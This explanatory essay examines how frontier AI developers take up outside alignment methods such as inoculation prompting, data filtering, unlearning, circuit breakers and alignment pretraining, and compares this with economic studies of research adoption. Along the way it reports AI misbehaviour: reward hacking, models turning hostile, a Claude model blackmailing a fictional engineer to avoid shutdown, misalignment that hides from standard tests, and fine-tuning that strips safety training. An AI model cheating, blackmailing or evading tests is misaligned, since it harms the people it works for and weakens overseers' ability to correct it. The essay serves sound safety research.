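An outside evaluation can reveal that a model behaves badly, but improving its behavior requires changing its training. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes how the Forum's member companies do this. The companies themselves developed the branded methods it lists, such as Anthropic's constitutional AI and OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which both use AI systems to generate training feedback from written principles.

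Outside researchers have proposed other ways to change what a model knows or how it behaves. Developers have disclosed using versions of three of these methods in core training, but it is not clear that an outside paper was the reason in any of the three cases.

### Inoculation prompting

A model learning to program may learn to pass a test by writing the expected answer into its code instead of solving the problem. Training on such cheating, known as reward hacking, can affect the model's behavior well beyond programming. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also became hostile to people in unrelated conversations, which they called emergent misalignment. The effect was much weaker when the users in the training data asked for insecure code for educational purposes.

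Inoculation prompting is a training method based on this observation. Engineers keep the bad answers in the training data but add an instruction that asks for them, such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case". They leave the instruction out when people use the model, which then shows much less of the bad behavior.

A simplified calculation shows why this could work. Suppose a model can either cheat or solve the problem honestly, and cheats with probability p. Fine-tuning on a cheating answer minimizes

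loss = −ln p

and pushes the model toward cheating with a strength proportional to 1 − p. If the model would cheat only 2% of the time under an ordinary prompt, the strength is 0.98. If an instruction to cheat raises p to 90%, the strength falls to 0.10. The model already does what the example demonstrates, so training has little left to change.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) propose roughly this explanation in *Inoculation Prompting*. They tested it by teaching a small model an invented association between a name and a style of answering. An inoculation prompt that relied on the association worked only after the model had learned it.

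Their simplest experiment trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. After training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English, often still in capitals. In another experiment, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without inoculation, the trained model used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When the researchers added the instruction to the Spanish examples only, the model reliably answered in French.

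Including the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in training prompts greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets. One dataset contained only odd tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The inoculated models still learned the narrow habits in their training data. For example, a model trained on insecure code wrote insecure code.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) published a paper with the same main title that month. They trained Qwen 2 7B entirely on cheating solutions to programming problems. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model wrote more correct solutions after training than before. It had apparently learned to follow instructions and write valid code without learning to cheat. Unrelated instructions, such as a ban on C#, worked much worse.

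Prompts that strongly provoked the bad behavior before training tended to inoculate best. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, the model didn't follow the instructions, so the researchers couldn't use this rule to choose a prompt.

The method can be brittle. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" was far better at stopping a small model from agreeing with users' wrong answers than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Two of the six models became more likely to follow requests to misbehave. The protection also seemed to weaken with longer training.

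Inoculation may also leave some of the misalignment in place but make it harder to find. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. They looked better on standard tests but gave misaligned answers under several other system prompts, including harmless ones. Tan and colleagues had also seen signs of this. A developer that tests an inoculated model only under its usual prompt could therefore conclude that the problem is gone when the model still behaves badly in fewer situations.

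### Anthropic's quick adoption

Anthropic tested the idea in reinforcement learning, which neither October paper had covered. The models it encouraged to cheat during training showed the least sabotage and deception elsewhere, and those it warned against cheating showed the most. In November 2025, Anthropic said it already used the technique in training Claude, as a backstop for cheating it fails to detect, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. The adoption lag was therefore about one month.

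The Wichers project's version of the method was not an outside method for Anthropic, which ran the project through its Fellows Program for outside researchers. Two Anthropic employees, Fabien Roger and Samuel Marks, advised the project and co-authored the paper. The other contributors came from the MATS program, the nonprofit Redwood Research and the research center Constellation. Because its employees were involved, Anthropic did not have to read the paper, test the method in reinforcement learning and build it into production in a month, which no company does.

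Tan's version came from researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk (a nonprofit), University College London, McGill University and the UK AI Security Institute. The two teams discovered that they were testing the same idea, and the Wichers team took the name "inoculation prompting" from Tan. Tan had also helped write the Betley paper, where the educational example first appeared. The lag is nine months if measured from that paper.

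Anthropic probably adopted the method quickly because the researchers had close ties to the company. The method also worked in Anthropic's own experiment and adds only one sentence to each prompt. But those merits alone should have attracted other companies, since the papers are free to read. Anthropic appears to be the only frontier developer that has said it uses the method, though others may use it without saying so.

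It's also unclear how much inoculation matters to Anthropic now. In August 2026, Anthropic described its efforts against reward hacking at length without mentioning it. In February, the company had undone three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to an imaginary reviewer. In April, it stopped changing its training environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of them for problems such as allowing cheating. Anthropic may still use inoculation as a backstop, but it evidently puts most of its effort into removing opportunities to cheat.

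A newer method could help show whether Anthropic adopts outside methods for their merit or because of its ties to the researchers. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to confine what a model learns from cheating that a monitor detects to a separate set of parameters, which are deleted after training. This can also remove cheating that the monitor missed. The project was part of MATS, has one author at Anthropic and appeared on Anthropic's research blog, so the company knows about it. But the experiments covered only small models. If Anthropic adopts the method before anyone has shown that it works at scale, ties to the researchers will look like the better explanation.

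### Filtering dangerous text out of pre-training data

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous facts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They pre-trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about biology that could help someone build a weapon.

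Their filter had two stages. The first searched each document for blocklisted terms, such as "pathogen", and passed the roughly 92% of documents that contained fewer than two. A small classifier then screened the rest. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used in training. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more blocklisted terms.

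The filtered models scored at chance level when judging answers to biology questions one at a time, and did about as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects. Their resistance to fine-tuning was more impressive. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, and a few hundred steps of this usually undo its safety training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of dangerous biology text, over ten times more than models with defenses added after pre-training. But that much fine-tuning took only about 17 hours on two chips, so a determined group could continue for much longer.

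Filtering doesn't help if the user supplies the missing facts. The filtered models did well on 1,000 questions when the prompt included a relevant scientific abstract. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company with a closed model could use this by giving only trusted users access to a database of sensitive knowledge.

Two months before *Deep Ignorance*, the Frontier Model Forum warned that removing all knowledge with both good and harmful uses would make models much less useful to scientists. The paper's results don't refute this, because a 6.9-billion-parameter model that still passes general tests may have lost knowledge that a vaccine researcher would want from a far more capable model.

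Companies were working on the same idea. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 19 August 2025), published the same month as *Deep Ignorance*, reported that Anthropic had used a classifier to remove information about weapons of mass destruction from training data and pre-trained models from scratch on the rest. This reduced accuracy above chance on a test of harmful knowledge by 33%. For example, if guessing scores 25% and an unfiltered model scores 40%, the filtered model would score 35%.

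OpenAI published its model card for gpt-oss in August 2025, the same month *Deep Ignorance* came out. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), the card states that OpenAI filtered the pre-training data for harmful content, especially about biological weapons. OpenAI reused filters from GPT-4o, which it had released 15 months earlier, in May 2024.

Anthropic and the *Deep Ignorance* team developed their training-data filtering in parallel, publishing too close together for either to have copied the other. O'Brien welcomed their similar results in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*. OpenAI was already filtering training data before either published. All three could draw on years of earlier work on removing toxic text from training data.

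OpenAI's use of filtering in core training is therefore well documented, but it can't have resulted from this outside paper. Anthropic's post describes an experiment and doesn't show that the company filters the data for its commercial models. O'Brien and colleagues note that several developers mention filtering, but that none explains precisely what it removed, how much, or how well the filtering worked. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a co-author, told Fortune, "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it."

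The outsiders mainly contributed evidence that others can check, because they released their code and models. Company researchers have already built on it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), by a team from Anthropic, Stanford and elsewhere, cites *Deep Ignorance* as a sign that filtering works and proposes filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. Its contact author, Neil Rathi of Anthropic, had also worked on Wichers's inoculation paper, which suggests that few people link outside alignment research to the company. The citation shows that *Deep Ignorance* influenced Anthropic's research, but not that it influenced Claude.

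### Unlearning and circuit breakers

Filtering requires a new pre-training run. Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a finished model instead. The best-known version comes from the March 2024 paper that introduced WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for making weapons. Nathaniel Li and colleagues, many of them at universities and the Center for AI Safety, fine-tuned models to minimize

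loss = ‖h(d) − cu‖² + α‖h(s) − h₀(s)‖²

Here d is dangerous text, s is safe text, h gives the model's activations in one layer, and h₀ gives those of the frozen original. The vector u points in a random direction, and c and α are constants. The first term drives the activations for dangerous text toward the same meaningless vector, so later layers receive no useful information from them. The second keeps the activations for safe text close to their original values.

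Li's team applied this to Zephyr-7B, the model that had helped popularize DPO. Its score on the biology questions fell from about 64% to 31%, where guessing gives 25%. Its score on a general knowledge test fell by only about a point.

Circuit breakers followed in June 2024, from Andy Zou and colleagues at the company Gray Swan AI, Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety. They replaced the first term with one based on the angle between the new and original activations:

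loss = max(0, cos(h(d), h₀(d))) + α‖h(s) − h₀(s)‖

The cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, training could move activations of (3, 4) to (4, −3), where the cosine is 0 because 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 0. The model then loses its usual way of processing harmful content, even partway through an answer. Engineers make the change with LoRA adapters in several layers. Zou's team reported that the method cut the success rate of attacks on two open models by close to 90%, with almost no loss of ability.

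Neither unlearning nor circuit breaking held up well once attackers could change the weights. O'Brien and colleagues summarize earlier tests in which unlearning was vulnerable to attack, hard to evaluate and prone to serious side effects. In their own experiments, circuit breaking quickly stopped working when the model was trained further on ordinary Wikipedia text. A customer who fine-tunes such a model for an innocent purpose could therefore remove the protection without noticing. Both methods probably fail because they block access to knowledge without removing it from the network.

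Circuit breaking's one advantage over filtering was that it made dangerous information in the prompt hard for models to use. Combining the two methods gave the broadest protection, but no combination stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant text.

No frontier developer appears to have disclosed using either method in core training. The Frontier Model Forum listed unlearning among "exploratory methods" in June 2025 and warned that modest fine-tuning with a small dataset might reverse it. The WMDP questions have had more success than the unlearning method published with them. Researchers widely use them to test safeguards, and *Deep Ignorance* used them to measure the effect of filtering.

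### Documents about well-behaved AI

Pre-training data contains a great deal of text about AI, including science fiction about machines that turn on people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text makes models behave worse. The team, which included O'Brien, came mainly from Geodesic Research, an independent group, and the universities of Cambridge and Oxford, with one member at the UK AI Security Institute. They used the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model as their baseline.

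The researchers asked models to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios, such as one where a system could secretly make its successor loyal to itself. They then had other models write millions of documents in which an AI faces similar choices, and made these about 1% of the training data. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The first column covers questions with matching documents, and the second covers questions without them.

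| Pre-training data | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The second column is more convincing because the researchers wrote the documents for the first from the test questions themselves. Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones, and the benefit persisted after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With a system prompt asking for good behavior, the model trained on good examples chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit, so a developer can try this without retraining from scratch. However, the test only involved choosing between two written options, which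 is much easier than behaving well in a long task.

Anthropic has tested something similar on its own models. Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to fix this. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (the company's written account of the values it wants Claude to have) and on stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning.

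Anthropic also tried training directly on scenarios like those in the test. Training on about 10,000 examples in which the model behaved well reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also explained the model's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. A dataset one-tenth the size, in which the model advised users about their own dilemmas, led to a slightly lower rate and also improved behavior on broader tests.

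Anthropic says it has applied these techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which is direct evidence of their use in core training. In *Claude is now alignment pretrained*, an outside advocate of the idea celebrated the news as Anthropic finally adopting what the writer and others had recommended for years.

The dates support only part of that account. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, two months before the Tice paper, so that paper can't have been the cause. Kutasov and colleagues relate their technique to Anthropic's earlier work on auditing models. The company also had other precedents, including *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, in which Hu, Wright and colleagues showed that documents merely discussing Claude's tendency to cheat could make a model cheat more or less.

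The advocate also names a February 2023 paper by Tomasz Korbak and colleagues, which used human preferences to guide pre-training. It is a more plausible influence because Samuel Bowman co-wrote both it and *Teaching Claude Why*, so at least one person on the project knew the earlier work well. Still, Korbak's team didn't train on stories about good AIs, and a shared author doesn't show that the company got the idea from the paper.

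### Adoption and the cost in capability

A common explanation for this is that companies adopt safety methods that don't make models less capable. This is plausible because a company whose model falls behind loses customers. Anthropic applied the same rule in an experiment where Claude devised its own alignment methods, described in Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. The company rejected methods that lowered scores on a fixed set of capability tests.

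The table compares the reported cost of each method with its disclosed use.

| Method | Reported cost in capability | Disclosed use in core training |
|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | Little or none on most tests | Anthropic |
| Filtering pre-training data | No clear loss outside biology | OpenAI |
| Documents about aligned AI | Up to 4 points on average | Anthropic |
| Unlearning | About 1 point | None known |
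| Circuit breakers | Under 1 point | None known |

A small loss of general ability is evidently not enough to get a method adopted. No developer is known to use unlearning or circuit breakers, although their reported losses are among the smallest in the table. Differences between studies can't account for this, because O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking on the same models and found similarly minor effects on general ability.

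Documents about aligned AI may be an exception in the other direction, since Anthropic adopted a version of them despite the largest reported drop in performance. But that drop of 4 points was measured in Tice's small models, and Anthropic's version may cause a smaller one. The month in which Anthropic stopped changing its training environments isn't a clear exception either. It must have been expensive, but a model that can't cheat has to learn to do the task, so the repairs may also have improved the model's abilities.

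Reports that a method has few side effects also depend on what researchers measure. Anthropic acknowledged that the methods it accepted in its experiment might have harmed abilities it didn't test. In one of Wichers's settings, inoculation made a model worse at following instructions even though the training data contained no bad behavior to suppress.

A company's other options for addressing the same problem seem to explain the five cases better. A company with a closed model can block questions about weapons with a separate classifier or a probe, and can update either without retraining the model. Circuit breakers would add little to that. The Frontier Model Forum says developers rely more on safeguards applied after deployment because developers can implement and assess these more reliably. But filtering conversations can't stop a model from learning to cheat in training, so inoculation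 would add more there. A company that releases its weights can't monitor copies running on other people's computers, so it has more reason to filter its training data, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

Five cases are too few to confirm this explanation. A method that solved a problem nothing else could solve, but made the model noticeably worse, would be a much better test of how much capability a company would give up. No developer had to make that choice with any of these five methods.

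## What firms and researchers say about uptake: surveys, statements and hiring

A company's documents may prove that it used a method without explaining why. The people who made the decision should know, and economists have long asked managers in other industries such questions. Nobody appears to have run a comparable survey at frontier AI developers. The evidence about AI consists of scattered statements, hiring data, and a few programs that bring outsiders closer to the companies.

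### Mansfield's surveys of American firms

The best-known survey is Mansfield's *Academic research and industrial innovation* (1991), which covered a random sample of 76 large American firms in seven manufacturing industries. Top research executives estimated what share of the products and processes their firms introduced between 1975 and 1985 would have been developed at least a year later, or not at all, without academic research from the preceding 15 years.

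| Industry | Products that depended on recent academic research | Processes that did |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 27% | 29% |
| Instruments | 16% | 2% |
| Metals | 13% | 12% |
| Information processing | 11% | 11% |
| Electrical equipment | 6% | 3% |
| Chemicals | 4% | 2% |
| Oil | 1% | 1% |
| Average | 11% | 9% |

Information processing is the closest of these industries to AI. Its executives said that another 17% of new products had received very substantial help from academic research, meaning that firms could have developed them without it, but at much greater cost. This brings the total to 28% of the industry's new products.

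Mansfield's question was much stricter than asking whether a product used academic work. Nearly every language model would pass the looser test, because AdamW or some other academic method went into it. But a developer without AdamW probably would not have lost a year, since it could have used Google's Adafactor, as the PaLM team did.

Mansfield (1998), in *Academic research and industrial innovation*, repeated the survey with 77 firms for 1986 to 1994 and called the overall results "very similar". According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, the delay between research and product had become significantly shorter. Martin and Tang (2007) review such studies in *The benefits from publicly funded research* and cite a larger German survey that confirmed Mansfield's results. They also cite a 2002 study in which 20% of private innovations drew on public research "to some extent", a looser standard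 that one would expect to give a higher figure.

All these numbers depend on what managers know. Martin and Tang warn that such surveys focus on large firms and that research managers may be biased or poorly informed. An executive may not know where an engineer found an idea. The executives Mansfield surveyed also had to estimate what would have happened without the research, which nobody could check. They thought the products that depended on it would have taken at least nine years longer on average.

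### Seven years in industry, months in AI

In Mansfield's first survey, firms took about seven years on average to get from an academic finding to a product on the market. If a product needed several findings, Mansfield counted from the last one. Larger firms took longer. Outside the metals industry, the fitted equation predicts a lag of about 6 years for a firm with $1 billion in annual sales and 9.5 years for one with $10 billion.

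By contrast, DPO, FlashAttention and several other recent AI methods were in disclosed use at a frontier developer within nine months. AI companies, some of them very large, therefore appear to take up research about ten times faster than Mansfield's firms did.

Much of this difference comes from how the lags are defined. Mansfield averaged over everything the firms had introduced, while an adoption lag ends when the first developer discloses using a method, and that developer is bound to be faster than the average user. Mansfield's firms also had to finish a whole product, which for a drug includes years of trials. An AI developer can add a method to a model it was going to build anyway. The recent AI cases also leave out slow adoptions that haven't happened yet. Some older methods took more than seven years to appear in the Llama and DeepSeek reports, which wouldn't be unusual in Mansfield's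 data.

Even in ordinary industry, the lag depends heavily on how it is measured. Adams, Clemmons and Stephan (2006) used citations to track how scientific findings spread through the American economy, and found that the most common lag between universities and firms averaged three years, less than half of Mansfield's figure. A company's scientists can cite a paper long before the company sells anything that uses it.

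Some of AI's apparent speed in taking up new methods is probably real. AI researchers post their papers as preprints, which can appear months or years before formal publication (Maganur and Kejriwal 2026, *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*). Many also release working code, so a company can test the method the same week.

### The expertise needed to borrow

In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) offer an explanation, drawn from older industries, for why some companies use a freely available method and others don't. They argue that a firm can recognize, understand and apply outside knowledge only if it already knows a good deal about the subject. Doing its own research gives a firm this knowledge, along with whatever the research discovers. A firm that neglects a field early may find it hard to catch up later because it can't tell which outside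 results matter.

Mansfield's data fit this argument. For each additional percentage point of sales that a firm spent on research and development, the share of its products that depended on recent academic research was about 2.2 percentage points higher. This spending explained only a tenth of the variation between firms, but once Mansfield accounted for it, the differences between industries were no longer statistically significant.

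Muon also fits the argument, because developers had to modify it and write new software before they could use it in very large models. A company without optimizer specialists could have read the same write-up and gained nothing from it.

Cohen and Levinthal warn that a team whose members all share the same specialized knowledge may work well together but stop taking in outside ideas, a problem known as the "not-invented-here" syndrome. Many firms rely on a few "gatekeepers", employees who follow outside research and explain it to their colleagues. Cohen and Levinthal recommend exposing many employees to outside work instead when a field changes quickly and it is unclear where useful ideas will come from.

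AI is an extreme example of such a field. Maganur and Kejriwal collected 44,832 papers from 2025 in the AI category of the main preprint server, or about 123 a day, compared with 12,520 from 2021. Nobody at a developer can read them all, so employees have to rely on signals such as a contest record, a popular open model or a recommendation from someone they know.

Personal recommendations may favor people who already work with the companies. Maganur and Kejriwal found that papers with both academic and company authors were less common than they would be if authors teamed up at random. If 80% of authors were academics, the rest worked at companies, and authors paired up at random, 32% of pairs would be mixed. A shortfall is weak evidence of a barrier, however, because people in any field tend to write papers with colleagues at their own workplace.

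### Do academic methods fail at scale, or do companies overlook them?

Keller Jordan, who led the work on Muon, is the most outspoken skeptic of academic results among practitioners with statements on record. Jordan trusts speed contests more than papers, and in 2025 gave that as the reason for not writing a formal paper on Muon. *Scaling Is Not Plug-and-Play*, an independent developer's account of trying to reproduce Moonshot's results with Muon, likewise concludes that intuitions from small models fail in large ones.

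The history of Muon suggests that contests have the same weakness, because a company that trusted only the Muon speed contest would have rejected a change that Moonshot needed. Moonshot's researchers wrote that with plain Muon, some weights grew too large over time, and that adding weight decay solved this. In the speed contest, which uses a small model, ordinary weight decay did more harm than good, according to varunneal.

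Papers and contests are also less separate than Jordan's remark implies. varunneal set several records mostly by trying methods from recent papers, including a variant of weight decay that did help the small model. An inventor of NorMuon, a modified version of Muon, entered the method in the contest and set another record. Papers supplied many of the ideas, and the contest helped show which ones worked. An academic who wants engineers to notice an optimizer would probably do better to spend a month on a contest entry than on a second paper.

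Others think companies ignore good work. The advocate who celebrated Anthropic's use of alignment pretraining thought it was long overdue. One could also call the adoption of the delta rule overdue, or complain that SOAP still has few known users.

Skeptics who say that published methods don't scale and supporters who say that companies are missing good ideas can both be right about the same method. The delta rule and hyper-connections, for example, both needed repairs before they were practical in large models. University groups often can't afford the large runs that would reveal what is wrong with a method, and a company will pay for them only if it already believes in the method. Some sound methods probably go unused for this reason, though nobody knows how many.

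When developers explain their choices, as Meta did for DPO and DeepSeek did for Muon, they mostly mention cost and performance, not who invented the method. Personal connections may still matter, since an engineer is unlikely to write in a technical report that the team tried a method because a friend recommended it.

Such statements can also be unreliable. Meta's two accounts of how it trained Llama 3 differ on its use of PPO. Outsiders have sometimes claimed more credit than the evidence supports, as with attention sinks and alignment pretraining.

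The available testimony is also unrepresentative. Employees of closed companies usually can't discuss training methods, so most public statements come from companies that publish a lot or from people who have left. Interviewers seek out the inventors of successful methods. They rarely ask someone whose optimizer wasn't adopted why companies didn't use it, and that person might not know the reason.

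### Researchers who move to companies

Martin and Tang identify seven channels between public research and the economy. One is published results, and another is trained people, who carry know-how that nobody has written down. For example, a researcher who spent two years getting an optimizer to work knows which settings failed and which warning signs to ignore, but would include little of that in a paper.

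Hiring is a large channel in AI. A study summarized by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago linked publications to US Census Bureau employment records for 42,000 AI researchers. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. In 2015 dollars, pay for the top 1% rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry and from $301,000 to $392,000 in academia.

The study describes the whole profession, not just frontier developers. Most of the growth in moves came from young researchers joining large firms at least 20 years old, a group that excludes OpenAI and Anthropic. Its figures may understate the current pay gap. In *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, Schneier mentions a reported Meta offer of $250 million over four years to one researcher.

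The best figure for how many professors work at the leading companies is a rough count by *The Atlantic*. It found more than 80 current or former professors at four companies, according to *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. In July 2026, *The Information* reported that departures from universities had accelerated. *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese account of that report by 张, names Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois, who both joined Meta that month. Maissam Barkeshli joined Anthropic in July, and Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California had gone to Google DeepMind on sabbatical in March.

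Companies also attract academics with their research resources. 爱范儿 reports that Anca Dragan of Berkeley joined Google DeepMind because research on the safety of frontier models required a company's data, computing power and budget. Joey Gonzalez, also at Berkeley, told The Information that it would be very hard to give up a company's resources and return to working with poorly equipped graduate students. Gonzalez expects most colleagues who left on sabbatical to stay in industry.

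Hiring can speed up the adoption of existing methods while reducing the supply of new ones. After a permanent move to industry, the researchers in the Census study published 65% fewer papers a year on average and filed far more patents. About 70% of those who moved were still at companies five years later, according to 爱范儿. Ruff (2026) makes a related point about software in *From Campus to Community Part Two*. Ray, which OpenAI used in training its largest models, came from a Berkeley lab that planned its work over five years. A student who leaves for a company after one year can't finish such a long project.

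Part-time appointments could reduce this effect by letting professors keep teaching and publishing. Before ChatGPT, many large AI labs offered them to established academics. Professors disagree about whether these appointments have become less common, according to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025).

### Hiring the inventor and using the method

A company that hires an inventor doesn't necessarily adopt the invention. OpenAI hired Jordan, who invented Muon, but hasn't said which optimizer it uses. The companies known to use Muon apparently adopted it without hiring him. OpenAI may well use Muon without saying so, and it may also have hired Jordan to develop a new optimizer.

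Philippe Tillet brought Triton to OpenAI, which is a clearer case of a hire bringing in a method than Hoagy Cunningham's move to Anthropic. Anthropic already had its own work on sparse autoencoders when Cunningham joined, so it gained a skilled researcher more than a particular method. Cunningham later led the design of a probe there.

Cohen and Levinthal would expect hiring an expert to work best where the expert's new colleagues already know the subject. They stress that a firm's ability to use knowledge depends on links between many people, so a lone expert may achieve little. This may explain why a company with many optimizer specialists, such as OpenAI, would value Jordan more than a company with none would.

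Many academic hires have nothing to do with training methods. In July 2026, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto announced that he was moving to OpenAI's safety division. Tiku (2026) reports in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that Google and Anthropic had hired three economics professors since May to study AI's effects on jobs. The number of professors who join a developer is therefore a poor measure of how many outside methods it adopts.

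### Model access, credits and fellowships

Developers also support researchers who stay outside the companies. In 2023, OpenAI gave a few academics, including Jacob Steinhardt and Daniel Kang, access to GPT-4 fine-tuning while it was still experimental. Yisu (2026), in the university newsletter *AI × LEARNING*, describes a much broader OpenAI effort in July 2026 to recruit 100,000 researchers on campuses. An effort that large seems more likely to bring in customers than to produce training methods.

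Chandar and Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, note that employees of leading companies use models months before the public can. Very little safety research needs frontier capabilities for its main result, so better access might help outside researchers mainly by letting them show that a method works on the model a company sells.

The computing credits for varunneal's experiments with Muon came from Prime Intellect, which isn't one of the frontier developers discussed here. Such support is affordable because the contest uses small models. varunneal hopes that some of the resulting improvements will enter frontier training, but no developer is known to have credited the experiments.

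The strongest evidence that support leads to adoption comes from fellowships. Anthropic's Fellows Program produced one of the papers on inoculation prompting, and a MATS project contributed to Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini. In both cases, an employee of the company had supervised or advised the project, and so already understood the method and could argue for it internally.

Selection could explain much of this success. Mentors choose talented applicants, and they choose problems that their own employers care about. A company is likely to use good work on such problems wherever it comes from. Anthropic could have learned of inoculation prompting without its fellows, because a team outside the program published the same idea that month, so the fellowship may have changed only how soon Anthropic was ready to use it.
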